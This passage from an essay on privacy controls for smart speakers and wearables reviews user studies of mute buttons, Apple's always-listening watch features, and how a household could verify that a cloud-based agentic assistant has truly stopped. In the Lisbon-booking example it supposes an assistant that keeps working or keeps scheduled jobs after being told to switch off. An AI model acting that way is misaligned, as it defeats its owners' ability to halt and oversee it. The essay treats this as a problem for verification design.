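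Makers also want to keep their designs secret. Manufacturers of secure telephones give technical data to the approving agency, which doesn't have to publish it. The part of the design that matters for a mute is small, and Apple has already published a diagram of its own. Demanding a company's entire firmware or its wake-word model would be much more intrusive, and inspectors would learn less from either about whether mute works.

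Updates are the strongest objection to certifying a whole device. If every firmware update voided the certificate, a maker might delay a security fix until a laboratory approved it, leaving owners exposed to hackers. Some updates also improve the safeguard, as when Meta made its glasses shut off the camera if someone destroys the recording light. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment for substantial modifications but not for ordinary security updates.

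A certificate limited to the mute circuit would avoid most of this difficulty. If software can't reconnect the microphone, no update can void the result, and the laboratory must retest only when the maker changes the board. The case for mandatory inspection is therefore good for hardware mutes and for lights that share a sensor's power line, but much weaker for wake-word detectors, which can change with every update and which no laboratory could test against everything a household might say.

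Inspectors would also need to buy some of their samples anonymously from shops. A maker that chooses the test unit can send one with better wiring, and a laboratory that depends on makers for its income has a reason to test less thoroughly. Anonymous purchases would not protect the owner of a speaker that someone altered after the sale. The secure-room program uses seals and repeated inspections to guard against such changes, but few households would want inspectors in their homes.

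## How much does users' trust depend on being able to verify?

Users' trust depends less on verification than they tend to think. In interviews, owners say they would unplug a speaker because they can't tell what its mute button does. In experiments, though, people trusted physical controls more than software even when they couldn't check that the controls worked.

### What people do when they want privacy

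For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it. They left privacy out of their recruitment notices to avoid attracting mainly people who worried about it.

Eleven of the 17 users knew that their speaker had a mute button, but only two used it, one of them to keep a child from playing with the speaker. Both doubted that it stopped the microphone, and one pointed out that the only sign of muting was that the speaker no longer answered. When the researchers asked users how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine first thought of unplugging it. One preferred unplugging because "I understand how electricity works". Four said that muting defeats the purpose of a device they bought to use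 hands-free. A few mistakenly thought the button silenced the speaker's voice, like the mute button on a television remote.

These users mostly spoke of unplugging the speaker as something they would do rather than something they had done. None of their diaries recorded any attempt to protect their privacy from the speaker. Six users had noticed accidental activations and found them funny.

Fifteen of the 17 users knew they could play back their recordings, but only one had deleted any. Three took the recordings as evidence that the speaker captured only their commands, although the maker keeps the log and could leave recordings out of it. Many users also reasoned that storing everything people say would take far too much space, but compressed speech takes up little space and transcripts take up even less. Lau and colleagues add that a company could collect everything about particular people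 if someone compelled it to.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues visited 24 households, in two rounds ten months apart, and interviewed 30 people aged 12 to 67 for about 90 minutes per visit. Participants tried the mute button and compared it with two add-on devices, a remote-controlled plug that cuts the speaker's power and the ultrasonic jammer in its glass candle holder. The researchers took the devices with them when they left, so the study captured first impressions, not long-term use.

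Everyone found the mute button the least convenient of the three, because they had to walk over to the speaker to press it. The plug avoided the walk but made them wait while the speaker restarted. Some also disliked having to remember whether the speaker was on, since a speaker without power looks much like one waiting for its wake word.

Participants trusted the add-ons more than the mute button, but said they would lose that trust if the speaker's maker or a company with a similar business sold the add-ons. They had little evidence that the jammer worked better than the button, because with either one they could observe only that the speaker stopped answering. They did know who had made each device and roughly how it worked.

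Some participants wanted a trustworthy control built into the speaker instead of a separate device. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this a contradiction, because the company that people suspect would supply the control. This overstates the problem, since a company can build a mute circuit that outsiders can inspect, so that customers don't have to rely on its word.

Protecting privacy can also be socially awkward. An early version of the jammer enclosed the speaker in a small cage with a door. Two people who tried it disliked it, partly because closing the door would show everyone in the room that they were worried about privacy.

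*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (Alorini, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, 13 of them men. Each received a kit with a diary, floor plans to mark and imaginary situations to respond to, such as a speaker switching on during a private conversation, and interviews followed in August and September 2024. Participants described muting the speaker, unplugging it and being careful about what they told it. Several unplugged it because they did not trust the mute button.

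Muting seems more common in this group than among the American users, but Alorini and colleagues do not report how many people muted or how often. Their kit also included questions about privacy from the first day, while Lau and colleagues left the subject until late in their interviews unless a participant raised it. The difference may come from the questions rather than the country or the seven years between the studies.

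### A microphone that visibly comes apart

People in these interviews found the mute button inconvenient and couldn't see what it did. Do, Arora and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the second problem in *Powering for Privacy*. They first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy. These people wanted to see for themselves that a microphone was off. Several said a light would not convince them, because the maker could wire it to come on regardless of what the microphone was doing.

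The researchers then built Candid Mic, a small wireless microphone in a case that opens like a clamshell. It has no battery. Light-sensitive cells in the bottom half produce the power, the microphone sits in the lid, and the wires between them run through the hinge. Closing the lid covers the cells and pulls the wires apart, and the owner can see the gap:

closed case → dark cells and parted wires → no power → no sound captured

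A patch inside the case serves as an indicator. It is magenta without power and turns clear at 0.45 volts, revealing green paper underneath.

Five of the cells power the microphone, together supplying about 1.25 millionths of a watt in ordinary room light. That is far too little for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so Candid Mic reflects a radio signal from a nearby transmitter instead of generating its own. It varies the reflection with the sound, and a receiver turns the variations back into speech.

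The experiment's sixteen participants all had privacy concerns about smart speakers, and some avoided the speakers for that reason. Each tried both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, half starting with one and half with the other. They watched a video about each device, asked it for the weather, and tested muting and unmuting. They then rated two statements from 1 ("not confident at all") to 5 ("completely confident").

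| Statement | Median, Echo Dot | Median, Candid Mic | Participants who rated Candid Mic higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| When muted, the microphone has no ability to hear me | 2.5 | 5 | 14 / 1 / 1 |
| When unmuted, the microphone has the ability to hear me | 5 | 4.5 | 0 / 10 / 6 |

The difference in the first row is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). A simple calculation shows why. Fifteen people preferred one device to the other. If each had been equally likely to prefer either, the probability that at least 14 would favor Candid Mic is

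(15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 16 / 32,768, or about 1 in 2,000

Participants mostly attributed their ratings to the visible break in the power line. One who said they knew little about electronics thought it logical that a disconnected circuit would not work. Others compared the break to unplugging a speaker at home.

### The disconnection was staged

Participants handled a mock-up of Candid Mic while a person secretly did the device's job, a method called Wizard of Oz. Do and colleagues had built a working version, but it needed steady light and had to face the antenna at a precise angle, so participants could not have moved it freely.

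When a participant opened the case and spoke, a hidden microphone recorded the request. A researcher behind a one-way mirror fed the recording to the Alexa app, and a wireless speaker played the answer. When the participant closed the case, the researcher stopped feeding sound to the app. A concealed 1.5-volt coin cell powered the indicator instead of the light-sensitive cells. The researchers explained all this to the participants at the end.

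This is an accepted way to test reactions to a design, and the finding about trust doesn't require a working microphone. But separating the wires in the hinge had no effect on the hidden microphone. The closed device failed to respond only because a researcher chose not to pass on what people said. This was equivalent to a software mute, with a person in place of the program, yet at least half the participants were completely confident that the device could not hear them.

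Participants had even tested the device by closing the case and speaking, and they got no answer, as they would have with a real Candid Mic. Perceptible assurance, the researchers' term for evidence of a sensor's state that people can perceive, can therefore raise trust without verifying anything.

Some participants were rightly suspicious of the device in front of them. One saw that the wires had parted but thought "potentially it could be deception". Another pointed out that the indicator would prove nothing if it belonged to a circuit unrelated to the microphone.

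The Echo Dot's low score is also a poor measure of what its button does. Amazon says the button disconnects the microphones, but Do and colleagues did not tell participants this, while their video about Candid Mic explained its disconnection. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the Echo's ratings. People with a background in computer science were also overrepresented among the participants. Participants could probably guess which device the researchers had invented, and may have rated it more generously as a result.

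The slightly lower confidence in Candid Mic when it was unmuted may also come from how the study was staged. A person had to relay each request by hand, which probably explains the slow or missing responses that three participants noticed.

### Does seeing the disconnection matter?

Candid Mic differs from an Echo Dot in many ways besides the visible wires, so the experiment can't show which difference people responded to. In *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) separated two of these differences, how the microphone is controlled and how its state is shown. They asked 261 people online to imagine having a private conversation in a hotel room near a voice assistant with one of six designs. Each design had either a physical switch on the device or a button in a phone app to control the microphone, and showed the microphone's state in the app, with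 a colored light, or with a plug that visibly disconnected behind a clear window.

The researchers combined answers to eight questions, each on a five-point scale, into a trust score. Their regression results give these averages:

| Control | State shown in the app | State shown by a light | Visible disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button in an app | 2.54 | 2.51 | 2.58 |
| Switch on the device | 2.97 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

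The switch raised trust by about 0.4 points. It also made people feel more in control and find the device easier to use. Showing the disconnection made no measurable difference. With a physical switch, trust was the same whether people could see the plug disconnect or had to rely on the app's report.

Visibility may still matter despite this result. After allowing for participants' attitudes to privacy, the visible plug added an estimated 0.11 points compared with the app, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.36. The upper end would be nearly as large as the effect of the switch. Participants also saw only pictures of the devices. Someone who holds a microphone and watches its wires separate may react more strongly, especially if they already distrust smart speakers, as everyone in the Candid Mic experiment did.

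The device's design explained only about 7.5 percent of the variation in trust scores. The rest came from chance and from differences between people, including how confident they felt about protecting their own privacy. If a maker added a better switch, many customers would probably remain suspicious, and many others would already have trusted the old switch.

In written answers, 68 percent of those who saw a switch described it as reliable. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that people assume a physical control physically disconnects the microphone, and that manufacturers therefore have a duty to make sure it does. But some buttons, such as the one on the Sonos One, only send a signal to the firmware.

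Misplaced trust could make people less careful. Ahmad and colleagues discuss the "control paradox", in which people take greater risks when they feel in charge, much as many people feel safer driving than flying. Someone who trusts a speaker's mute switch might have conversations near it that they would otherwise have in another room. If the switch only mutes the speaker in software and an attacker controls the device, that person is worse off than a skeptic who unplugs it. The researchers measured how risky people thought the device was, but not how they behaved around it, so this concern is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

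### Three principles for controls that people understand

In *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, Do and colleagues turn Candid Mic and two other prototypes into general advice for designers. They propose three principles:

- **Direct physical manipulation.** The owner changes the sensor's state with an action that makes sense from everyday life, such as covering a lens.
- **Perceptible assurance.** The owner can see or feel what state the sensor is in, and physics ties that sign to the sensor itself. For example, an indicator might draw on the same power as the microphone.
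- **Activation that follows intent.** The sensor starts only when someone deliberately acts, and stops by itself when they have finished.

The other prototypes are a laptop webcam cover and an RFID tag, a chip that responds by radio to a nearby reader, as in contactless cards and key fobs.

| Prototype | How the owner turns it on | What the owner sees | How it turns off | Participants in the trust study |
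|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam cover | Presses a button | A film over the lens turns clear | Automatically, when the webcam's light goes out | 20 people who already used webcam covers |
| Candid Mic | Opens the case | Wires meet at the hinge; the patch turns green | The owner closes the case | 16 people with privacy concerns |
| RFID tag | Presses on a well of conductive liquid | Red liquid bridges a gap in the antenna | Automatically, when the owner lets go | 17 people |

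Most people who cover their webcam by hand report that they sometimes forget to cover it again after a call. The prototype webcam cover closes automatically. It uses a liquid-crystal film that is opaque unless current flows through it, so it also covers the camera if its power fails. A separate sensor, with no electronic connection to the laptop, detects whether the webcam's light is on. If malware turns off the light to hide a recording, the film turns opaque and blocks the picture. Participants trusted this cover more than a manual one to be in place when they wanted it.

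An owner can also check the cover by starting the camera and seeing whether the film hides the room on the screen. The tag's owner can hold the tag up to a door reader without pressing the well and see whether the door opens. Either test can show that the protection doesn't work, but passing doesn't rule out a second camera or a more powerful reader. A microphone is harder to test because its owner can't see what it picks up.

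Candid Mic does not fully meet the third principle. It stays on until someone remembers to close it, so if the case is left open overnight, the microphone keeps working for as long as there is light. It also has to be opened by hand. Lau's participants gave the same inconvenience as a reason for not using the mute button, and greater trust would not remove it.

### When the visible part is only for show

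Do and colleagues warn that companies could use the three principles for "privacy theater", meaning controls that look protective but do little. Their example is their own invention, the Candid Mic. Someone could hide a supercapacitor, which stores electrical energy, inside it so that the microphone kept working after the wires had visibly separated.

It would not take much. A one-farad capacitor charged to 2.5 volts holds

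½ × 1 × 2.5² ≈ 3.1 joules

At 1.25 microwatts, that would run the microphone for about 29 days. Such capacitors leak, but even if nine-tenths of the energy were lost, the microphone could listen for almost three days with its case shut. Candid Mic's low power use lets it run on room light, but also makes a hidden power supply easy to fit.

A product can also mislead people unintentionally. *Making Privacy Graspable* (Tiefenau, Gerlitz and colleagues, 2019) describes the Privacy Hat, an object that mutes an Echo Dot when someone places it on top. Visitors can see from across the room whether the hat is in place. The four people in the focus group wanted a hat that covers the whole speaker because it would feel more secure. But the hat does not block sound. A distance sensor detects it and a small computer then triggers the Echo's own mute button, so even a thick hat protects users only as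 well as that button does.

Someone could check a Candid Mic properly by opening it, comparing the parts with a published design and measuring whether any voltage remains at the microphone when the case is closed. Most owners won't do this, but a simple, visible design makes it easier for those who do, because the hinge leaves fewer places to hide something than a circuit board with hundreds of parts.

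### Buying the microphone from someone else

Some participants told Do and colleagues that if they did not trust the manufacturer, inspecting the microphone would not change their minds. To address this, the researchers propose selling the speaker without any sensors. Customers would buy a microphone from a different company that doesn't profit from recordings, and microphone makers could then compete on privacy.

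The iPhone's orange microphone dot is a more convincing check on other companies' apps than on Apple itself, because Apple has little reason to cover up for another company. One company usually makes a smart speaker's microphone, mute button, light and cloud service, so none of these is an independent check on the others. The households that Chandrasekaran and colleagues visited reached much the same conclusion when they said they would prefer add-ons from a different company.

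Separating the microphone from the speaker has practical advantages beyond trust. A software update can't add a microphone to a speaker built without one, so an inspector would only have to check each hardware version once. An attacker who took over the speaker's software would have no microphone to switch on while the separate one was closed. Sonos already sells a speaker without microphones.

But customers would still have to trust the microphone company, which could build a hidden power supply, sell itself to an advertiser or simply make mistakes. They would also have to trust that the speaker has no microphone. And separation doesn't affect what happens to speech once the owner opens the case, because the speaker's maker still receives the recording and decides how long to keep it. Do and colleagues exclude that stage from their threat model.

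Nobody has tested whether separation would increase trust in practice. The evidence comes from interviews, and actual buyers may not want to pay for two devices from two companies when one does the same job. Several of Chandrasekaran's participants said an add-on should cost no more than the speaker.

### Distrust and buying

Many people who distrust smart speakers own one anyway. Ahmad and colleagues cite a spring 2020 survey in which about 24 percent of American adults, or 60 million people, owned a voice assistant device. Do and colleagues cite a report in which more than half of American smart speaker users had privacy concerns. Both figures are too old to describe the market in 2026.

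The interviews suggest several reasons. Eleven of Lau's 17 users accepted less privacy in exchange for convenience, some after thinking it through and others out of resignation. Two had once tried hard to avoid services that collect personal data but gave up because it took too much time. The other six had either never connected the speaker with privacy or preferred not to think about it. Three of the 17 had received their speaker as a gift, and two lived with a spouse who had set it up.

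Sales are therefore weak evidence either that customers trust a product or that their worries are insincere, because a person can dislike the terms and still want the music and timers. Sales figures also leave out people who didn't buy because of distrust. Of the 17 non-users Lau and colleagues interviewed, eight didn't use a speaker because of privacy or security concerns, and nine because they saw too little use for one. Some of the eight said they might buy one if a company addressed their concerns, so a verifiable off-state could win some customers, but the study is too small to estimate how many.

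The same is true of nearly every number in this research. Lau's 17 users were not a random sample of owners, since all lived near one university and 11 saw themselves as early adopters of technology. Even if they had been, the two who used the mute button would mean only that somewhere between 1 and 36 percent of owners did. For Candid Mic, 14 out of 16 would mean about 62 to 98 percent, but only among people who already worry about smart speakers. Ahmad's sample was much larger but consisted of paid online workers in the United States who had used voice assistants.

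In the three prototype studies and Ahmad's survey, participants also reported what they believed about a device they had just encountered. None of this research tracked whether greater trust led participants to mute more often, speak more freely or stop unplugging the device at home. Tiefenau and colleagues planned a four-week trial that would have measured some of this. They intended to lend people modified Echo Dots that log every use of the mute button, and to introduce the Privacy Hat after two weeks.

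## What would a verifiable off-state require of an assistant that acts on its own?

Most of the controls in these experiments switch a microphone off. That is nearly enough for an assistant that only answers requests, because it has nothing to answer when it can't hear. An agentic assistant, by contrast, carries out tasks over time without a new request for each step. It may listen all day for things worth noting, and it may keep working on a company's server after every microphone in the house has lost power.

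### Two features that listen unasked

On September 9, 2026, Apple announced the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4 with two listening features. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of nearby speech as text when the wearer presses the watch's crown twice. Siri Recap listens to conversations through the day and writes short summaries of them. Both stay off until the owner turns them on. Apple released them to developers in a beta on November 3 and bars anyone under 18 from using them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*.

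9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes Apple's privacy overview on how Siri Recap begins. A small AI model on the watch constantly checks whether anyone nearby is talking. When it detects a conversation, the watch sends sound to a buffer in its exclave, an isolated part of the chip. The MacBook Neo uses a similar exclave to draw its camera dot.

Apple describes the remaining steps on a support page. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to a matching exclave on the wearer's iPhone, which turns it into text. The iPhone then removes filler words, repetition and signs of tone until less than half the text remains. It sends this condensed version to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested servers, where a language model writes the summary. Some context goes with the text, such as the calendar entries and place labels ("home" or "grocery store")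 mentioned in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a forensic examiner's reading of the overview.

*With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes wearing a Series 12 with beta software over Thanksgiving weekend and the following Monday. In a café, Siri Recap summarized Cox's chat with a barista, who didn't know the watch was listening, and the barista's conversations with other customers while Cox typed in a corner. At home, it summarized Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room. Apple says Siri Recap gives priority to conversations in which the wearer takes part. This was one reporter's test of unfinished software, but it shows that Siri Recap can still summarize very private conversations between other people.

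### What "not stored" leaves out

Apple says these features don't record or store audio. If so, there is no sound file for a thief, a court or Apple to obtain. But the watch is still listening. With Siri Recap on, it captures speech, processes it and sends it to the phone, which sends a condensed version to a server. An off-state rules out capturing, processing and sending speech.

Live Rewind is a less obvious case. It transcribes speech from before the user activates it, so the watch must already have captured that speech. The press starts only the transcription, although Apple writes that the feature "only activates when you deliberately double-press the Digital Crown". In the passage that 9to5Mac quotes, Apple explains that sound flows into a buffer where new audio continuously replaces the old. Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), a collection of reactions to the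 announcement, also had the impression that Live Rewind always runs in the background. The press sets off a chime to alert people nearby, even if the watch is on silent, but the chime comes after they have said what the watch will transcribe.

Apple claims end-to-end encryption for the finished summaries as they sync between the owner's devices. That encryption can't cover the summarizing step, because the servers have to decrypt the condensed transcript before a model can summarize it. Apple says the servers store nothing and that independent experts can verify this. On its support page, Apple doesn't offer the same verification for the exclaves in the watch and phone, which handle the sound itself.

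The forensic examiner expects a full copy of the data on a watch or phone to contain no audio from these features. Finding any would refute Apple's account, but its absence would be weaker evidence, because the isolation that keeps apps out of an exclave probably keeps most examiners out too.

Some critics reject the distinction between recording and transcribing. The blogger Dr. Drang, whom Tsai also quotes, asks whether a transcription isn't "a type of saving". The difference probably mattered little to Cox's partner. Siri Recap's summaries leave out the exact wording and don't attribute remarks to speakers, but they may include names that people mention. The wearer can have summaries deleted automatically after up to seven days, or save them for longer.

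The watch notifies its wearer when a scheduled Recap starts or stops, but people nearby get no sign. Thorin Klosowski of the EFF told Whittaker (*Watch what you say*, 2026) that Apple's approach largely protects its customers' data and does little for anyone else. The technology writer John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes, sees an advantage in limiting the feature to the watch. People could hide a phone in a conference room to get summaries of a meeting they didn't attend, but a watch has to be on its wearer's wrist. That is a good argument about planted devices, but Cox's weekend shows that a wearer can be close enough to capture a conversation without being part of it.

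A router log would not help much either, because the condensed text is even smaller than a full transcript and the phone sends it along with all its other traffic.

### Pendants, a speaker with a battery and a retired setting

AI pendants go further than the watch. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes several. Bee, a $50 Amazon device worn on the wrist or clipped to clothes, records everything it hears and has a mute button. Friend, a $129 pendant, listens constantly and sends its wearer unprompted messages, such as good wishes before an interview. Omi, which costs $89, runs its wearer's conversations through ChatGPT.

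False activation has little meaning for a device like this. The unprompted Ray-Ban Meta recordings were a fault because the wearers had not started the assistant, but a pendant that made the same recordings would be working normally. The mute button is the only thing meant to stop the pendant from listening, so it matters even more whether that button controls a circuit or a program.

More of these products are coming. Meta bought the pendant company Limitless in 2025 and plans to begin testing an always-on pendant in 2027 (Horsey, 2026, *What Meta's AI Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy*). Apple has reportedly postponed its own pendant and is relying on the watch instead (Chawake, 2026, *Apple reportedly put its AI pendant on hold*). The Ear (Note), earbuds from the phone maker Nothing due in December, has a recording case with red and green lights and a large button marked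 "TALK" (Diaz, 2026, *The Ear Note is Nothing's screenless AI recording device*). If recording starts only when someone presses a button, the device is normally off, which makes its behavior much easier to check.

OpenAI is planning a home speaker for early 2027 with a camera, designed to learn about its users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the speaker will also have a battery. If it does, unplugging it would not turn it off.

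A maker can change what owners are able to check, as Amazon did when it withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" in March 2025. The option was available on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon moved the people who used it to "don't save recordings", under which audio goes to the cloud and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. Under the old setting, an owner with a router log could have caught an Echo sending audio, because an audio upload is large. Now only someone with access to Amazon's servers can check that the recordings are deleted. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) links the change to Amazon's push for "agentic capabilities" and notes that customers who choose not to save recordings lose personalized features.

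### Five things "off" can mean

An owner who tells an agentic assistant to switch off may want any of five things, none of which guarantees the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors have no power | A visible break in the circuit, or a voltage measurement at the muted microphone | The owner, if the design is simple; otherwise an engineer |
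| None of the owner's other devices is capturing anything | A complete list of those devices, with the same evidence for each | The owner, for known devices |
| No task is running in the cloud | Signed statements from attested servers whose software is in a public log | Outside researchers or an auditor |
| No credentials are live and no jobs are scheduled | Each website's own list of connected services, and the server's list of jobs | The owner, for the credentials; an auditor, for the jobs |
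| Nobody makes further use of stored data | Destruction of the only key that decrypts it, or an inspection of the company's systems | An auditor, regulator or court |

A credential is whatever lets the assistant act in the owner's name. Many websites issue an access token, a string of characters that the assistant presents instead of a password. The website can show the owner which services hold tokens and cancel them on request. An airline or email provider usually has no reason to hide the assistant's access, so its list is independent evidence. The list is not independent if the same company runs both the assistant and the email account.

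Some websites accept an access token until it expires without checking whether the owner has cancelled it, so if tokens last an hour, the assistant may be able to act for up to an hour after cancellation. If the assistant logged in with the owner's password, cancelling tokens doesn't help, and the owner has to change the password and end every open session.

Further use of stored data is the hardest to rule out. Deleting an entry in an app may leave copies on the company's servers. If every copy is encrypted and the owner has the only key, destroying the key makes all of them unreadable, including forgotten backups. This could work for saved Recap summaries, whose keys Apple says it doesn't hold, but not for data that a company can read. In *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, for example, Apple acknowledges that it stores transcripts of Siri interactions and may review some of them.

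### A travel booking, half done

Suppose a household asks its assistant to arrange a weekend in Lisbon. The assistant runs on a company's servers, and the household uses it through a smart speaker and an iPhone app. One member wears an Apple Watch with Siri Recap and Live Rewind turned on. By 8:40 p.m., the assistant has paid for the flights, reserved a hotel room that it must confirm by midnight, and scheduled a search for train tickets to run at 6 the next morning. Then friends arrive, and someone tells the speaker to switch off.

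The speaker can carry out a spoken command only in software, because the command can't move a mechanical switch. Someone has to press the mute button or pull the plug. The command also has no effect on the watch's own features, so the wearer has to turn off Siri Recap in the watch's Control Center and Live Rewind in an app on the phone.

On the phone, the owner can withdraw the assistant's permission to use the microphone, and the operating system enforces that choice against the assistant's maker. The phone can also keep an Apple Intelligence Report, which lists the requests that Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have processed, including those from the watch. If the owner turned on this report beforehand, it should show the next day whether Siri Recap sent anything during the evening. But Apple's software writes the report, which doesn't cover what other companies' assistants do on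 their own servers.

If the server stops work on the trip at once, the household has flights but may lose the hotel room. If it finishes the booking first, it stays active after someone has told it to switch off. It could also cancel the flights, but that might incur a fee and would require using the household's accounts again. No choice is right for everyone, so the assistant should ask or follow a rule that the household set in advance. Pausing the trip is not enough if the search at 6 stays on the schedule, because the assistant would then be in something like standby, with a timer set to wake it.

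| Where | What the household does | What it can confirm today | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Mutes or unplugs it | If unplugged, that it has no power, provided it has no battery; if muted, that it doesn't answer | That the mute button disconnects the microphones |
| Watch | Turns off both features | That the settings show them as off | That the watch has stopped filling its buffer |
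| Phone | Withdraws the assistant's microphone permission | That the permission is off and no orange dot appears | Apple's software |
| Assistant's server | Cancels the booking task and the 6 a.m. search | That the app no longer lists them | That neither is still running |
| Airline, hotel and email accounts | Cancels the assistant's access | That each company's list no longer includes the assistant | That the assistant's maker won't use what it has already read |

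Canceling access to the accounts is the closest the household can get to unplugging the server. The server may keep running, but once the tokens stop working, it can't use them to read the household's email or change the booking.

If train tickets arrive in the household's inbox at 6, the assistant wasn't off. If none arrive, the server may have canceled the search or run it and found nothing suitable.

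### Six requirements

Each gap in this example points to something that a verifiable off-state would need.

1. The assistant should be off by default after a fault. A speaker should restart muted after a power cut, and a server that loses contact with the household should stop working on its tasks.
2. A physical switch should break the power or signal line of every microphone and camera. An assistant that controls a home's devices may also be able to change their settings, and a software mute is one of those settings.
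3. Each sensor should share its power line with a light. On a device that listens all day, the light would be on all day, and people might stop noticing it. But a visitor who looked would at least get a correct answer.
4. The owner should be able to cancel the assistant's access at each website, without going through the assistant.
5. The server should issue a signed receipt when it stops, or record the fact in a public log.
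6. Outsiders should be able to inspect the circuits and the server's software.

No assistant on sale appears to meet all six requirements, though some products meet one or two. For example, Home Assistant Voice has a physical switch that software can't override, and Apple lets researchers inspect its server software.

A receipt could follow the same pattern as attestation, with the server signing the phone's random number together with its own current state:

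(random number, 8:41 p.m., running tasks: 0, scheduled jobs: 0, stored credentials: 0)

The signature would not guarantee that the reply was true, but it would make a false reply easier to prove. If the airline's records showed the assistant using the household's account at 6 the next morning, they would contradict the signed reply, and the household could take both to a regulator or a court. A signed reply would be less useful against a company that secretly kept analyzing old transcripts, because no outside company would have a record of the analysis.

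### Is proof from a server practical?

A cloud company could object that it can't prove such a negative. Its service runs on thousands of machines, and attestation describes only the servers that answer a challenge, so a copy of the household's data could be on another machine or in a backup. Private Cloud Compute avoids part of this problem by deleting each request after answering it, but an assistant that is booking a trip has to store its progress for hours. Inspection also costs money.

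The objection is strong for data the company can already read. It is weaker for running tasks, because the household needs only good evidence that no computer can read the details of its trip or act in its name, not proof that no computer anywhere is working.

Keys that expire could provide this. The server would store the task's progress in encrypted form, and the phone would hold the key. The phone would lend the key to an attested program for, say, ten minutes at a time, and the program would delete it unless the phone renewed the loan. Engineers call such a loan a lease. When the owner switched the assistant off, the phone would stop renewing, so

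time until the task stops ≤ length of one lease

An eight-hour task would need 48 ten-minute leases. Shorter leases would stop the task sooner, but a phone that lost its connection in a tunnel would be more likely to interrupt the booking. The same rule would make "off" the default after a fault.

A lease still depends on the attested program deleting the key and the household's data, and on nobody physically tampering with the server. It also can't take back details the assistant has already given to a hotel. No maker appears to offer such leases for a household assistant. But Apple and Google already run attested servers for individual AI requests, so cost alone is no longer a convincing reason to rule out server-side evidence.

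### What people would give up

The first drawback of a physical switch is the loss of hands-free use. A voice command can't reverse a physical mute because the device can't pick it up, and someone with limited mobility may not be able to reach the switch.

Emergencies are a more serious problem. If a speaker restarts muted after a power cut, a person who falls that night can't use it to call for help. The new Apple Watches also listen for sirens, alarms and doorbells, which Apple says is especially useful for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. A switch that disconnected the watch's microphones would also stop these alerts.

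Makers could let owners choose exceptions. Someone who depends on voice calls could set the bedroom speaker to restart with its microphone on and a light showing that it is on. A separate emergency button could also power the microphone only when pressed, though someone who has fallen might not be able to reach it.

Stopping an assistant halfway through a task can cost money. For example, it may have booked flights for a trip but not a hotel. The assistant could reduce this risk by reserving everything first and paying only when the whole trip is ready. That would also give the household more time to change its mind.

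### Raising your voice or looking at the speaker

A smart speaker could keep its main microphone off until a simpler sensor turned it on, without anyone pressing a button. *Listen Only When Spoken To* (Mhaidli, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype with two such controls. In one, a second microphone measured only loudness, and the main microphone came on when someone spoke above a set level. In the other, a depth camera turned on the main microphone when someone faced the smart speaker. With either control, the person still had to say "Alexa".

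Ten students first tested whether these controls made the speaker harder to use by asking it to flip a coin from 1.5 to 4.5 meters away. Adding either control to the prototype made no statistically significant difference, but an ordinary Echo Dot responded more reliably than any version of the prototype.

In a second experiment, nine pairs of participants planned a trip, a restaurant visit and a movie. They used the speaker for some steps and were told to keep other parts of the conversation private from it. Each pair tried both controls and an ordinary mute button.

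| | Mute button | Raised voice | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of private parts with the microphone off | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 50.8 |
| Participants who ranked it first for usability | 5 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Participants who ranked it first for privacy | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The mute button's main weakness, which the medians don't show, is that people forget to press it. In four of the nine sessions, the pair forgot it for all of the private parts, even though the researchers had told them to keep those parts private. People would probably forget more often at home, without instructions. Most participants still considered the button the most private option because they liked controlling it themselves and seeing the light turn red. Only the difference between gaze and the button was statistically significant,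 so the experiment doesn't show that raising one's voice protects people better than a button.

A loudness sensor keeps the speaker hands-free, and a shout for help would still turn on the microphone. But a loud argument, which a family might especially want to keep private, would also turn it on. Gaze control needs a camera, which made many participants uncomfortable. Gaze control also makes the light hard to check, because looking at the speaker turns on the microphone.

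Mhaidli and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to trust the sensor that activates the microphone. An inspector could check the loudness control more easily than a wake-word detector, because the loudness control only compares one number with a threshold. In the prototype, though, software made that comparison and switched the microphone, so an attacker who controlled the software could bypass the check. A manufacturer could instead build the comparison into a fixed circuit.

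Both controls suit people who want the assistant to hear only what they say to it. But Siri Recap and the pendants are meant to pick up what people say to each other. If their microphones came on only when someone addressed the device, they would miss most of the conversations they are supposed to summarize.
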